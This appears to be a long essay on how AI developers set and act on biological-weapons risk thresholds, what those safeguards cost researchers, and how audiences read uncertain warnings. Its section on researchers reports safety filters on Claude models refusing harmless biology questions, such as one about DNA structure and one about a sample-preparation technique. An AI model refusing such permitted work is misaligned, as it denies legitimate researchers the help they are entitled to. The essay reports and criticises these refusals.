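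A mistake does less damage if it can be reversed. The rule applies to each year separately, so a developer can adopt the $50 million safeguard for one year while someone runs a trial, and drop it if the trial rules out an important effect. At worst, the developer has wasted $50 million and frustrated some biologists for a year.

In practice, though, a safeguard may be hard to drop, since no executive wants to be the one who removed it before an attack. Whoever adopts a safeguard should therefore set a date for reviewing it and name a result that would end it. Otherwise it may stay in place because nobody has collected the evidence that was missing when it was adopted.

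### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

AI developers have mostly relied on thresholds instead of explicit cost-benefit calculations. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of *if-then* commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Such commitments are hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has exceeded that level.

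In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks, and people had written higher-scoring plans with it. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

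None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's policy didn't require that evidence. The company could keep the weaker protections only if it determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, had met that condition. Claude Sonnet 4, which made smaller gains than Opus 4, did not come near the thresholds of concern either, so the rule did not require stronger protections for every new model. Anthropic also had to determine that Opus 4 didn't need the still stricter ASL-4 protections.

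The burden of proof was therefore on the developer, as it is on a drug company that wants to sell a new medicine. But a regulator decides whether the drug company has met that burden, and Anthropic decided this for itself. The burden achieves less when the company that bears it also decides what counts as "sufficiently far below". Ho and Berg suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust, because a worrying result means extra work and delay for the developer.

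Anthropic kept the precaution fairly narrow. Its main new tool was a set of safety classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at long, detailed help with weapons work and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights.

One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that has reached the ASL-3 threshold differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The distinction made no difference to people using the model at the time, but it mattered later because Anthropic said it might return to weaker protections if it found that they would suffice.

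### OpenAI's "High" designation

Two months later, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" despite the uncertainty.

The test results were mixed. OpenAI reports that the agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions, and that it scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory procedures. SecureBio found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that required searching through many sources. On ten such questions the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. (SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 typically got wrong, which made the agent look somewhat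 better by comparison.)

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, but its strongest evidence concerned people with more training.

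OpenAI based its decision on how small improvements accumulate. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 50, and four successive models score 44, 46, 48 and 50. Each is only two points above the last, so a company that asks only whether its new model is much more dangerous than the previous one will never act. OpenAI thought its earlier models were already just short of the danger threshold, and that another small improvement might take the agent past it.

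This is a good argument for comparing models with a fixed standard, but it doesn't show where that standard is set. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before the agent's release, had placed o3 below the High threshold. The agent performed much like o3 on many of the tests, and outsiders can't tell what result would have kept it below the threshold too. OpenAI then designated GPT-5 as High in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence.

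At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, the people who judged the evidence worked for the developer. A group of OpenAI's leaders assesses the remaining risk and advises management on whether to release a model, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI admits that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It argues that waiting for an attack before choosing the right level of protection would be unacceptable. That is true, but a company could instead wait for a laboratory trial, which is much less dangerous.

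### The thresholds of 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had divided the problem into two levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, says a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. According to the notes, Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" this threshold, partly because the information it gave was specific enough to save even experts substantial time.

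That is firmer language than Anthropic used for Opus 4, but the evidence is mostly of the same kind. Saving an expert time is different from enabling a novice to succeed. Anthropic has taken the same approach with Claude Opus 5, treating it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. At the CB-1 level, a developer would now need good evidence to justify removing the safeguards.

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, although it was less sure than it had been about earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A year earlier, by contrast, uncertainty about the lower threshold had been enough for Anthropic to apply the stronger protections to Opus 4.

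The wording of the threshold had changed shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an outside tracker of company policies, the earlier version focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version, which took effect on May 26, requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says it was meant to track the danger more closely.

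The new wording may well be better, since "help" can mean almost anything. But it also sounds harder to meet, because a model could greatly speed up a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them. If a company rewrites a threshold while its models are approaching it, people may suspect that the company has raised the threshold. The company could address that suspicion by grading the same model under both wordings and publishing both results.

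Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Some revision is unavoidable when the systems change so quickly, but an outsider who wants to hold the company to its commitments has to keep checking which version applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for outside review of the company's risk reports, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. Outside review could partly offset the weakness of letting a developer judge its own evidence.

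In the comparable case of cyber attack, OpenAI said on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. This doubt alone led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, so the burden of proof was on OpenAI before the finding as well as after it. On September 1, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It still released the model, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

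In biology, by contrast, OpenAI still had no definitive evidence when it moved from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and expensive laboratory experiments. A precautionary label in cyber security may therefore last a few weeks before someone can confirm or withdraw it. In biology, a developer should expect the uncertainty to last much longer, so the safeguard's drawbacks matter more.

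### The case for waiting

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* makes the most thorough case that the evidence was too thin. The paper reviewed four studies of whether LLMs help people gather information and plan attacks. One had no comparison group, two were the early null results from RAND and OpenAI, and the last reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was significant. The same contractor took part in three of the four. The paper concluded that the available science did not support popular concerns and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

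That was a fair reading in 2024, but later planning trials have found clearer gains. The paper did not claim that future models would be harmless. Several of its writers worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI companies that would have to pay for any safeguards, but its argument is based on published studies that readers can check.

The paper's advice on where to direct effort has held up better than its conclusion about risk. It recommended studying every step from idea to attack and focusing policy on AI systems built for biology, or trained to do particularly well at it, rather than on all general-purpose models. Narrower rules would burden ordinary users less, but they would miss some of the danger because the models that beat virologists at troubleshooting were general-purpose.

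David Relman, the microbiologist who was shaken by a chatbot's plan, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk from AI in biology. He still thinks scientists and policymakers are unprepared. These views are consistent. If experts disagree about whether the annual risk is 0.01% or 1%, the same safeguard may be justified under the break-even rule at either figure. Disagreement is a good reason to wait only if some of the estimates are low enough to change the decision and waiting is likely to resolve the disagreement.

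### What safeguards cost researchers

Biologists have complained for some time that chatbots refuse harmless questions. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that, in one week, a version of Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses. A filter that behaves like this annoys honest users and provides less protection than its strictness suggests.

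In September 2026, they gave several models a research question about a technique for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four models with freely downloadable weights answered, and Quick, an expert in the subject, graded their answers between 60% and 85%. Two of the downloadable models got the best grades.

This was one question with one judge, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen. If it is typical, it counts against the filter on both sides of the break-even rule, because the refusal took up some of a researcher's time and anyone who wanted the answer could get it elsewhere. But because the question was harmless, the downloadable models' good answers don't show that they would help as much as Claude with making a weapon. The share of the loss that the filter prevents depends on that comparison.

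Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, or more than 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may still be worthwhile if one of the 95 would have led to an epidemic, but it explains why so many biologists have had harmless requests refused.

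Developers can reduce false blocks. Hindustan Times reports that the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions at release, and that an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. In the example above, the same reduction would leave about 160 false blocks for each dangerous request. Most of the original false blocks were evidently avoidable, provided the update didn't also let through many more dangerous requests.

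A developer can also have a weaker model answer a request instead of refusing it. According to The Irish Times, Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user then loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which is small for a student checking a definition but could be large for a scientist working on a hard problem, who is most likely to need the better model.

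Vetting is meant to solve this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give approved users access to abilities they withhold from the public. Under Anthropic's 2025 system, an organisation needed an established relationship with the company and a record of following its rules. Large pharmaceutical firms can easily meet such conditions, but a small laboratory or an independent researcher may not.

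Access granted to vetted institutions may also reach some of the people who worry specialists most. In Righetti's model, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and many of them work at institutions that would pass vetting. Dario Amodei told an audience in June that AI companies could build on the procedures drug companies already have for handling dangerous material. These procedures help, but a disgruntled employee has usually passed the employer's checks. Anthropic therefore continues to monitor vetted users and can turn the filters back on.

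### The case for building safeguards early

Ho and Berg defended the ASL-3 decision but took seriously the objections that a lack of laboratory skill or equipment might still stop an amateur. They replied that some tacit knowledge isn't physical and that many people may already have access to a laboratory. Although these replies don't show that the danger is real, they make it harder to rule out, which is all Anthropic's rule required.

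In an essay for METR, one of the organisers of the 2025 laboratory trial gives a practical reason for starting on safeguards early. Recent filters against weapons requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a developer starts building only after a trial has found a danger, it will have to delay its next model or release it unprotected. The 2025 trial's results came out about six months after it ended. If they had shown a large uplift and a developer had then spent six months building a filter, the filter would have been ready about a year after the trial ended.

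The essay distinguishes between when a company should start developing a safeguard and when the safeguard must work reliably. This removes some of the apparent conflict between acting cautiously and waiting for evidence. A company that builds a filter but leaves it off pays for the engineering without refusing any researcher's request. There is therefore a strong case for building the filter early even if the probability of danger is low, and the company can require more evidence before turning it on.

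But a company can't learn everything about a filter without using it. Anthropic gave two reasons for protecting Opus 4 before it knew whether it had to. It wanted to be ready, and it expected to improve the protections through use. The change to Fable 5's filters supports the second reason, since the company removed most of the false blocks after release. It might learn much of the same from a trial on a small share of users, with less disruption to users overall.

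Early action by a few careful companies has a limit, because attackers will tend to choose the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose. A developer with an excellent filter may prevent very little harm if its competitors have none, and only rules that apply to every developer can fix that. When Ho and Berg looked at eight developers in 2025, they found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.

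### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess several severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons, and to set out in advance how much risk they would accept, with a safety margin for what their tests might miss. Each developer still proposes its own standard for acceptable risk, but it has to justify its decision to a regulator, which is an improvement on justifying it only internally.

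In August 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended that CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, begin with the worst biological outcomes, identify the abilities that could lead to them, and only then design tests. It warned against tests that lack rigour or address less serious dangers. A weak government test could be worse than none, because a developer could cite a pass as official proof of safety.

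Leading AI companies and scientists have also urged Congress to require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, but Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that this had not yet become law. Screening would work against attackers whichever chatbot they used, if any. It would place little burden on most researchers, who would only have to show that they are legitimate customers.

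In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. It will be an independent non-profit, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the government's announcement. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing mainly computing, credits for their models, and special access, so the value of these contributions depends partly on how useful the models turn out to be. AISI remains responsible for testing AI models and will receive another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

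The government can justify much of the lab's work without deciding whether AI helps attackers. Suppose the lab spends its £100 million of public money in a single year and reduces the damage from a £1 trillion epidemic by 1%. The spending would break even if such an epidemic had a 1% chance of happening that year from any cause. Natural pandemics on roughly that scale struck in 1918 and 2020, so the natural risk alone may be high enough. But better vaccines wouldn't protect against a chemical weapon or a cyber attack, so governments still have to judge the claims about AI for those threats.

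## How audiences interpret confident and doubtful statements

Officials who decide on safeguards rarely read a whole risk assessment. They are more likely to see a sentence or two, such as OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence of danger, and must judge from that how worried the writer was. For decades, psychologists have studied how people interpret such sentences, but mostly with examples about the climate, weather, medicine or investments, and mostly with students or members of the public as participants. Applying their results to officials who read warnings about AI therefore takes some guesswork.

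### Words for probability

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were somewhere in between.

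The colleagues had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was likely. A vague phrase makes this easy because each committee member can read their own opinion into it. A company's safety committee that settles on "we cannot rule it out" may have done the same.

A similar misunderstanding came before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military planners thought the invasion had about a 30% chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote their report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. We can't know whether he would have cancelled the invasion if the Joint Chiefs had given him the number.

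These are anecdotes about officials. Experiments are more systematic, but most tested other people. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, studied the terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses for defined ranges of probability. They recruited 223 volunteers from a university community, 60% of them students, and asked them what probability the IPCC's authors had meant in each of 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's list of definitions, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each term.

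| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the text | Median reading, numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, people's readings drifted towards the middle of the scale. The last row matters most for catastrophes, which are usually improbable. When the IPCC meant less than one chance in ten, the typical reader understood one in three. But the wording of the sentences may have caused some of this error. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and some of the results contained two negatives, which may have confused some volunteers. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent.

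Access to the IPCC's list of definitions barely helped. Only 6% of people who could open the list gave a range for "very likely" that fell within the IPCC's own, compared with 3% of those who had no list. Putting the numerical ranges in the sentence worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the intended range, down from 53%.

FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a later, much larger study of 10,000 people in 24 countries, in which 27% read the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they had the numbers. *Lost in translation?* compares British and Chinese readers and finds that the Chinese readers departed much further from the intended meanings. Readers in Beijing may therefore interpret an American AI company's warning quite differently, even if the translation is good.

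Verma, Howgego and Padma report that one of the people who drafted an IPCC summary saw no need to change the terms, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had raised a serious objection. This is weak evidence, because people who misread a word usually don't know it, and Kent's colleagues hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either.

### What people hear in "could"

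Warnings about weapons often say what something *could* do. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, asked people to complete sentences about products whose performance varied. If a laptop's battery lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the best result, which was also rare. But in another experiment, people who read statements with "can" thought they described something probable.

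Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same mismatch in five experiments about global warming, rising seas and similar subjects. People used "can" for the highest values in a forecast, however improbable, yet they thought outcomes described this way had a substantial chance of happening. The pattern held in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible".

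Later experiments cast some doubt on the idea that speakers favour extreme outcomes. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen found in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* that people given a free choice tended to predict ordinary outcomes, though they still overestimated how likely those were. This matters little for "could kill millions", because the writer has already picked an extreme outcome and the audience may still take it to be fairly likely.

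In his model of biological attacks by small groups, Righetti puts the annual chance of a deadly epidemic at about 0.15% without help from advanced AI, and his range for deaths goes up to ten million. If one such epidemic in 20 exceeds that range, the chance of more than ten million deaths is about 0.0075% a year, or one in 13,000. "A small group could kill ten million people" is a fair summary of the model, but a listener who took it to mean a 10% chance each year would overestimate the risk more than a thousandfold.

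"Could" may also make dangers sound more common than benefits. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, reports five experiments with messages about products such as cosmetics and drugs. People thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended effects. If this carries over to AI, people who read that a model could help to cure diseases and could help to spread them may think the second is more likely. But AI is very different from these products, and nobody appears to have tested whether the finding applies to it.

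Sherman Kent noticed that intelligence analysts used "could" in two ways. Sometimes they wrote that the Soviets "could" develop a certain radar, meaning that the Soviets had the ability, although there was no evidence that they were doing it. At other times "could" meant only that something was possible. "This model could help a novice make a weapon" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that testers have established the ability and nobody has yet misused it, or that they don't know whether the model has the ability. The first claim is much stronger, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which one the writer intended.

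Some listeners will instead discount the warning. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of this research, cites a study in which people trusted worst-case climate forecasts less than forecasts that gave the whole range. A warning that mentions only the millions of deaths may therefore lead some people to overestimate the danger and others to distrust the warning.

### "We cannot rule it out"

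Teigen lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too vague to be useful. But some American intelligence estimates of the 2000s came with a readers' guide that defined "we cannot rule out" as describing an unlikely or remote event whose consequences were serious enough to mention.

AI companies use "cannot rule out" differently from intelligence analysts. When Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, it meant that the evidence was not good enough to exclude the possibility. The phrase would have been justified whether the company thought the chance was 5% or 60%. An official who learned the phrase from intelligence estimates may therefore take it to mean "remote" when the writer means "perhaps as likely as not". Someone who has read many alarming headlines may instead overestimate the chance.

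Experiments on similar phrases suggest that wording affects decisions even when people agree about the probability. Teigen describes one about Marianne, a migraine patient who was considering a controversial treatment. Nearly all the people who read that there was "some possibility" it would help recommended it, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. Yet people take both phrases to mean a chance of 30% to 35%. Of the people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. "Some possibility" draws attention to the treatment working, while "quite uncertain" draws attention to it failing.

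An official could make different decisions on the same evidence depending on whether a report says "there is some possibility that this model helps novices" or "it is quite uncertain that this model helps novices". Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) tested a similar difference in wording with climate risks. They replaced the IPCC's negative terms for low probabilities, such as "unlikely", with positive terms that conveyed about the same chance. In a role-playing exercise, people who read the positive terms failed to take a needed precaution less often, although participants considered the negative terms more useful for making decisions.

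Negative wording may also lead audiences to think that experts disagree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes an imaginary round-table discussion in which a scientist comments on a forecast of rising temperatures. People more often thought he disagreed with the others when he used a negative phrase. The effect was modest, but it could matter in a field where readers already expect experts to disagree.

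Although "cannot rule out" contains a "not", it means that the danger remains possible, so it probably draws attention to the danger. This is a guess, because no published experiment appears to have measured what the public or officials understand by "cannot rule out" or "could kill millions" in a statement about AI. Companies and governments have still based important announcements on such phrases.

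Repetition can make a vague phrase sound stronger. According to Teigen, people who hear two financial analysts each call a rise in share prices "rather likely" conclude that it is "quite likely". This makes sense if the analysts have separate information. In 2025, several AI companies said in quick succession that they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice. But they relied on overlapping kinds of evidence, including the same virology test, so the later statements added less than independent ones would have. The agencies that agreed about Iraq's biological weapons relied on evidence that overlapped even more.

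The name of a threshold can also mislead people. One health authority proposed calling a medical risk "high" if it exceeded 1%, but Teigen reports that students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50%. OpenAI's "High" refers to a level of ability, not a probability. A reader who sees that OpenAI rated a model "High" in biology could easily think the company expects an attack.

### Why confidence persuades, until it fails

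Listeners pay attention to how knowledgeable a speaker seems as well as to the probability he gives, and they take confidence as one sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) described two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser's probabilities matched how often he was right, and the other's were more extreme than his record justified. People tended to prefer the second adviser, and they thought he knew more.

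This advantage can disappear when people find out who was right. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a court case. At first, they found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. But when a witness turned out to have made a mistake, he lost more credibility if he had been confident about that point, and he could end up less credible than a hesitant witness who had made the same mistake.

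Neither study was about officials, and a juror learns about a mistake within days, whereas a mistaken claim about weapons may not be exposed for years. The agencies that were sure about Iraq's weapons benefited from their confidence throughout the debate over the war, and lost credibility only after inspectors had searched the country. Someone who says that AI could one day enable a biological attack may never be shown to be wrong, because no deadline has passed and no experiment has ruled it out. Confidence therefore probably benefits speakers more in this field than in a courtroom, and listeners should give it less weight.

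The same applies to people who are confident that there is no danger, since many years can pass without an attack even if the danger is real.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Experts sometimes hide their doubts because they fear that the public will stop listening. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people saw only a figure on a topic such as migration or global warming, others saw the figure with a numerical range, and others were told in words that it was uncertain.

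People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of that reduction. An expert who can give a range therefore seems likely to lose little trust by giving it. Saying "There is some uncertainty about this figure" reduces trust more, perhaps because readers can't tell whether it means a little uncertainty or a lot.

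This is encouraging, but the experiments used facts that statisticians can measure fairly well. Righetti's range for the annual risk of an epidemic with an advanced AI system runs from 0.15% to 13%, and a reader may reasonably wonder whether someone who gives a range that wide knows anything at all. Teigen reports that people think a wide range shows knowledge when the quantity varies, as the price of an air ticket does, but ignorance when there is a single right answer, such as the distance to the destination. For weather, where nobody expects precision, people have trusted forecasts that give a range more than those that give a single value.

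Readers who trust a range can also misunderstand it, because, as Teigen notes, people often treat every value inside it as equally likely. The interval for novices' uplift in the 2025 laboratory trial ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so such a reader would think a 2.6-fold uplift as plausible as no uplift. But by the formula used earlier to update on that trial, the result fits "no effect" about six times as well as it fits a 2.6-fold uplift.

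Doctors sometimes tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often guess this and adjust. An official who suspects a company of playing down bad news may likewise assume the risk is higher than its statement suggests, and will overestimate it if the company meant exactly what it wrote. According to Teigen, people also trust a manager who says "it is very uncertain" more than one who says "I am very uncertain". This gives speakers a reason to present their own ignorance as a fact about the world. In AI and biology, though, much of the uncertainty does come from tests that nobody has run.

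Numbers would remove some of these misunderstandings, but people tend to prefer giving estimates in words and receiving them in numbers. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, add that words remain imprecise even when they are assigned numerical ranges. They also say that verbal terms help speakers save face and can steer listeners without seeming to.

### What national security officials did with numbers

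Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested a common objection to giving officials numbers, which is that they will mistake a guess for a measurement and act rashly. In total, 407 national security officials volunteered for the research. In one set of experiments, officials considered proposals for hypothetical military operations. Some received the chances of success as numbers and others in words.

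The result contradicted the objection. Officials who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information first. Perhaps "a 30% chance" makes the other 70% harder to ignore than "a fair chance" does, as Kennedy's experience suggests.

Although numbers may help officials when they read an assessment, the officials did worse when they had to produce the probabilities themselves. Using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly those whose estimates were already poor. Friedman and colleagues think training might correct this.

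These experiments are the most relevant ones for anyone who has to brief a government, but in a proposed raid, going ahead is clearly the risky action. Releasing an AI model risks an attack, while restricting it risks wasting money and delaying research. We therefore can't infer from the military examples whether reading "a 0.1% chance" will make an official more or less willing to impose safeguards, and she might well consider the chance negligible.

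### Repeated warnings

Each new model from the leading companies now tends to come with a similar warning. If years pass without an attack, people may stop paying attention to these warnings. Nearly all the evidence on this *false-alarm effect* comes from severe weather warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the share was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other differences between the tornadoes and places, although it is hard to be sure they controlled for all of them.

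Studies of people who live with the warnings give a different impression. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether its residents took shelter, and residents' beliefs about that share were unrelated to the actual figure. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied people on the Atlantic coast who faced two hurricanes within a few months, and found that an unnecessary evacuation order for the first had little influence on their decisions about the second.

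Experimental results fall somewhere between these findings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when it produced more false alarms. A modest cut in false alarms made little difference, but telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions.

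Some survey respondents may have said they took shelter when they did not. Death counts are more reliable, but they don't show why people died. On balance, false alarms probably do some harm, though less than forecasters fear.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Everyone in a town knows by the next morning whether the tornado came, but there is no set time when people find out whether a model could have helped a novice make a weapon. If nothing happens, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A developer that adds a filter when it issues a warning makes it harder to learn whether the warning was right.

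When someone warns that a danger could occur and it doesn't, listeners may count the warning as a false alarm, which would often be unfair. A forecaster who correctly gives each of ten dangers a 10% chance should expect about nine of them not to happen. He will look unreliable to anyone who remembers his "could" as "will". It helps if he stated the 10% at the time, because people can then check whether about one in ten of his warnings came true.

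### Attackers and rival governments

Potential attackers read public warnings too. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and described it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (The Atlantic, 2004).

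The memo is good evidence that a warning about weapons can attract people who want to use them. Zawahiri seems to have been drawn by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. American officials and commentators had presumably made that claim to get defences funded, and it may have been untrue. Al-Qaeda later worked on biological weapons but is not known to have produced a usable one.

It is unclear how often this happens. The memo is one man's account, written to persuade colleagues to back a project, and he may have mentioned the enemy's fear because it made the weapons sound impressive. Righetti saw no such effect on al-Qaeda from COVID-19, which was a far more vivid demonstration than any official's speech. A warning that exaggerates how easy a weapon is might even lead attackers to try it and fail, when they could have killed people with a simpler method. But this outcome is not reliable,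 since some of them might succeed.

Experts should still speak about the danger, because voters and legislators can't pay for defences against something they have never heard of. One more general warning probably adds very little to what an attacker knows, since by now he has little need of a company to learn that people worry about AI and biological weapons. A statement about which step a certain model helps with, or which model has the weakest safeguards, could add much more.

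Rival governments may care less about whether a terrorist could use a model than about whether its owner's government will. During the Second World War, an exaggerated fear that Germany was developing biological weapons helped lead Britain and the United States to develop their own. After the war, investigators found little sign of an offensive German programme.

Something similar could happen with AI. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that one of its models would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic was describing a danger it wanted to prevent, but an official in another country might read the same sentence as news that American weapons scientists have a powerful new assistant, and ask for one too. Denials may not help. Iraq told the truth when it said it had no biological weapons left, and hardly anyone believed it. Most evidence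 of how foreign governments have interpreted such statements is hidden in their secret assessments.

### Hearing a warning as an advertisement

Hindustan Times reports that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025, Anthropic added that "our aim is not alarmism". This remark can do little to persuade a sceptic, because a company that wanted publicity would say it too. A sceptic has more reason to believe a company that gives something up. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, which was presumably expensive, and a company that only wanted to impress customers could have issued the warning and kept working.

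Even a pause is not conclusive, since it can also be good publicity. But a listener who dismisses every warning from a developer loses information, because developers see their models before anyone else does. Listeners can avoid this by judging a warning on which tests the company ran and whether outsiders repeated them, rather than on how worried the company sounds.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried most participants more in any case.

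This finding answers the complaint that catastrophic warnings distract people from existing problems. But the participants reported how concerned they were, not whether they believed the person giving the warning. To find out how many people interpret such a warning as advertising, researchers could show several groups the same statement about biological risk, attributing it to a developer for one group, a government institute for another and a university for a third. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

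### How people read the Active Site trial

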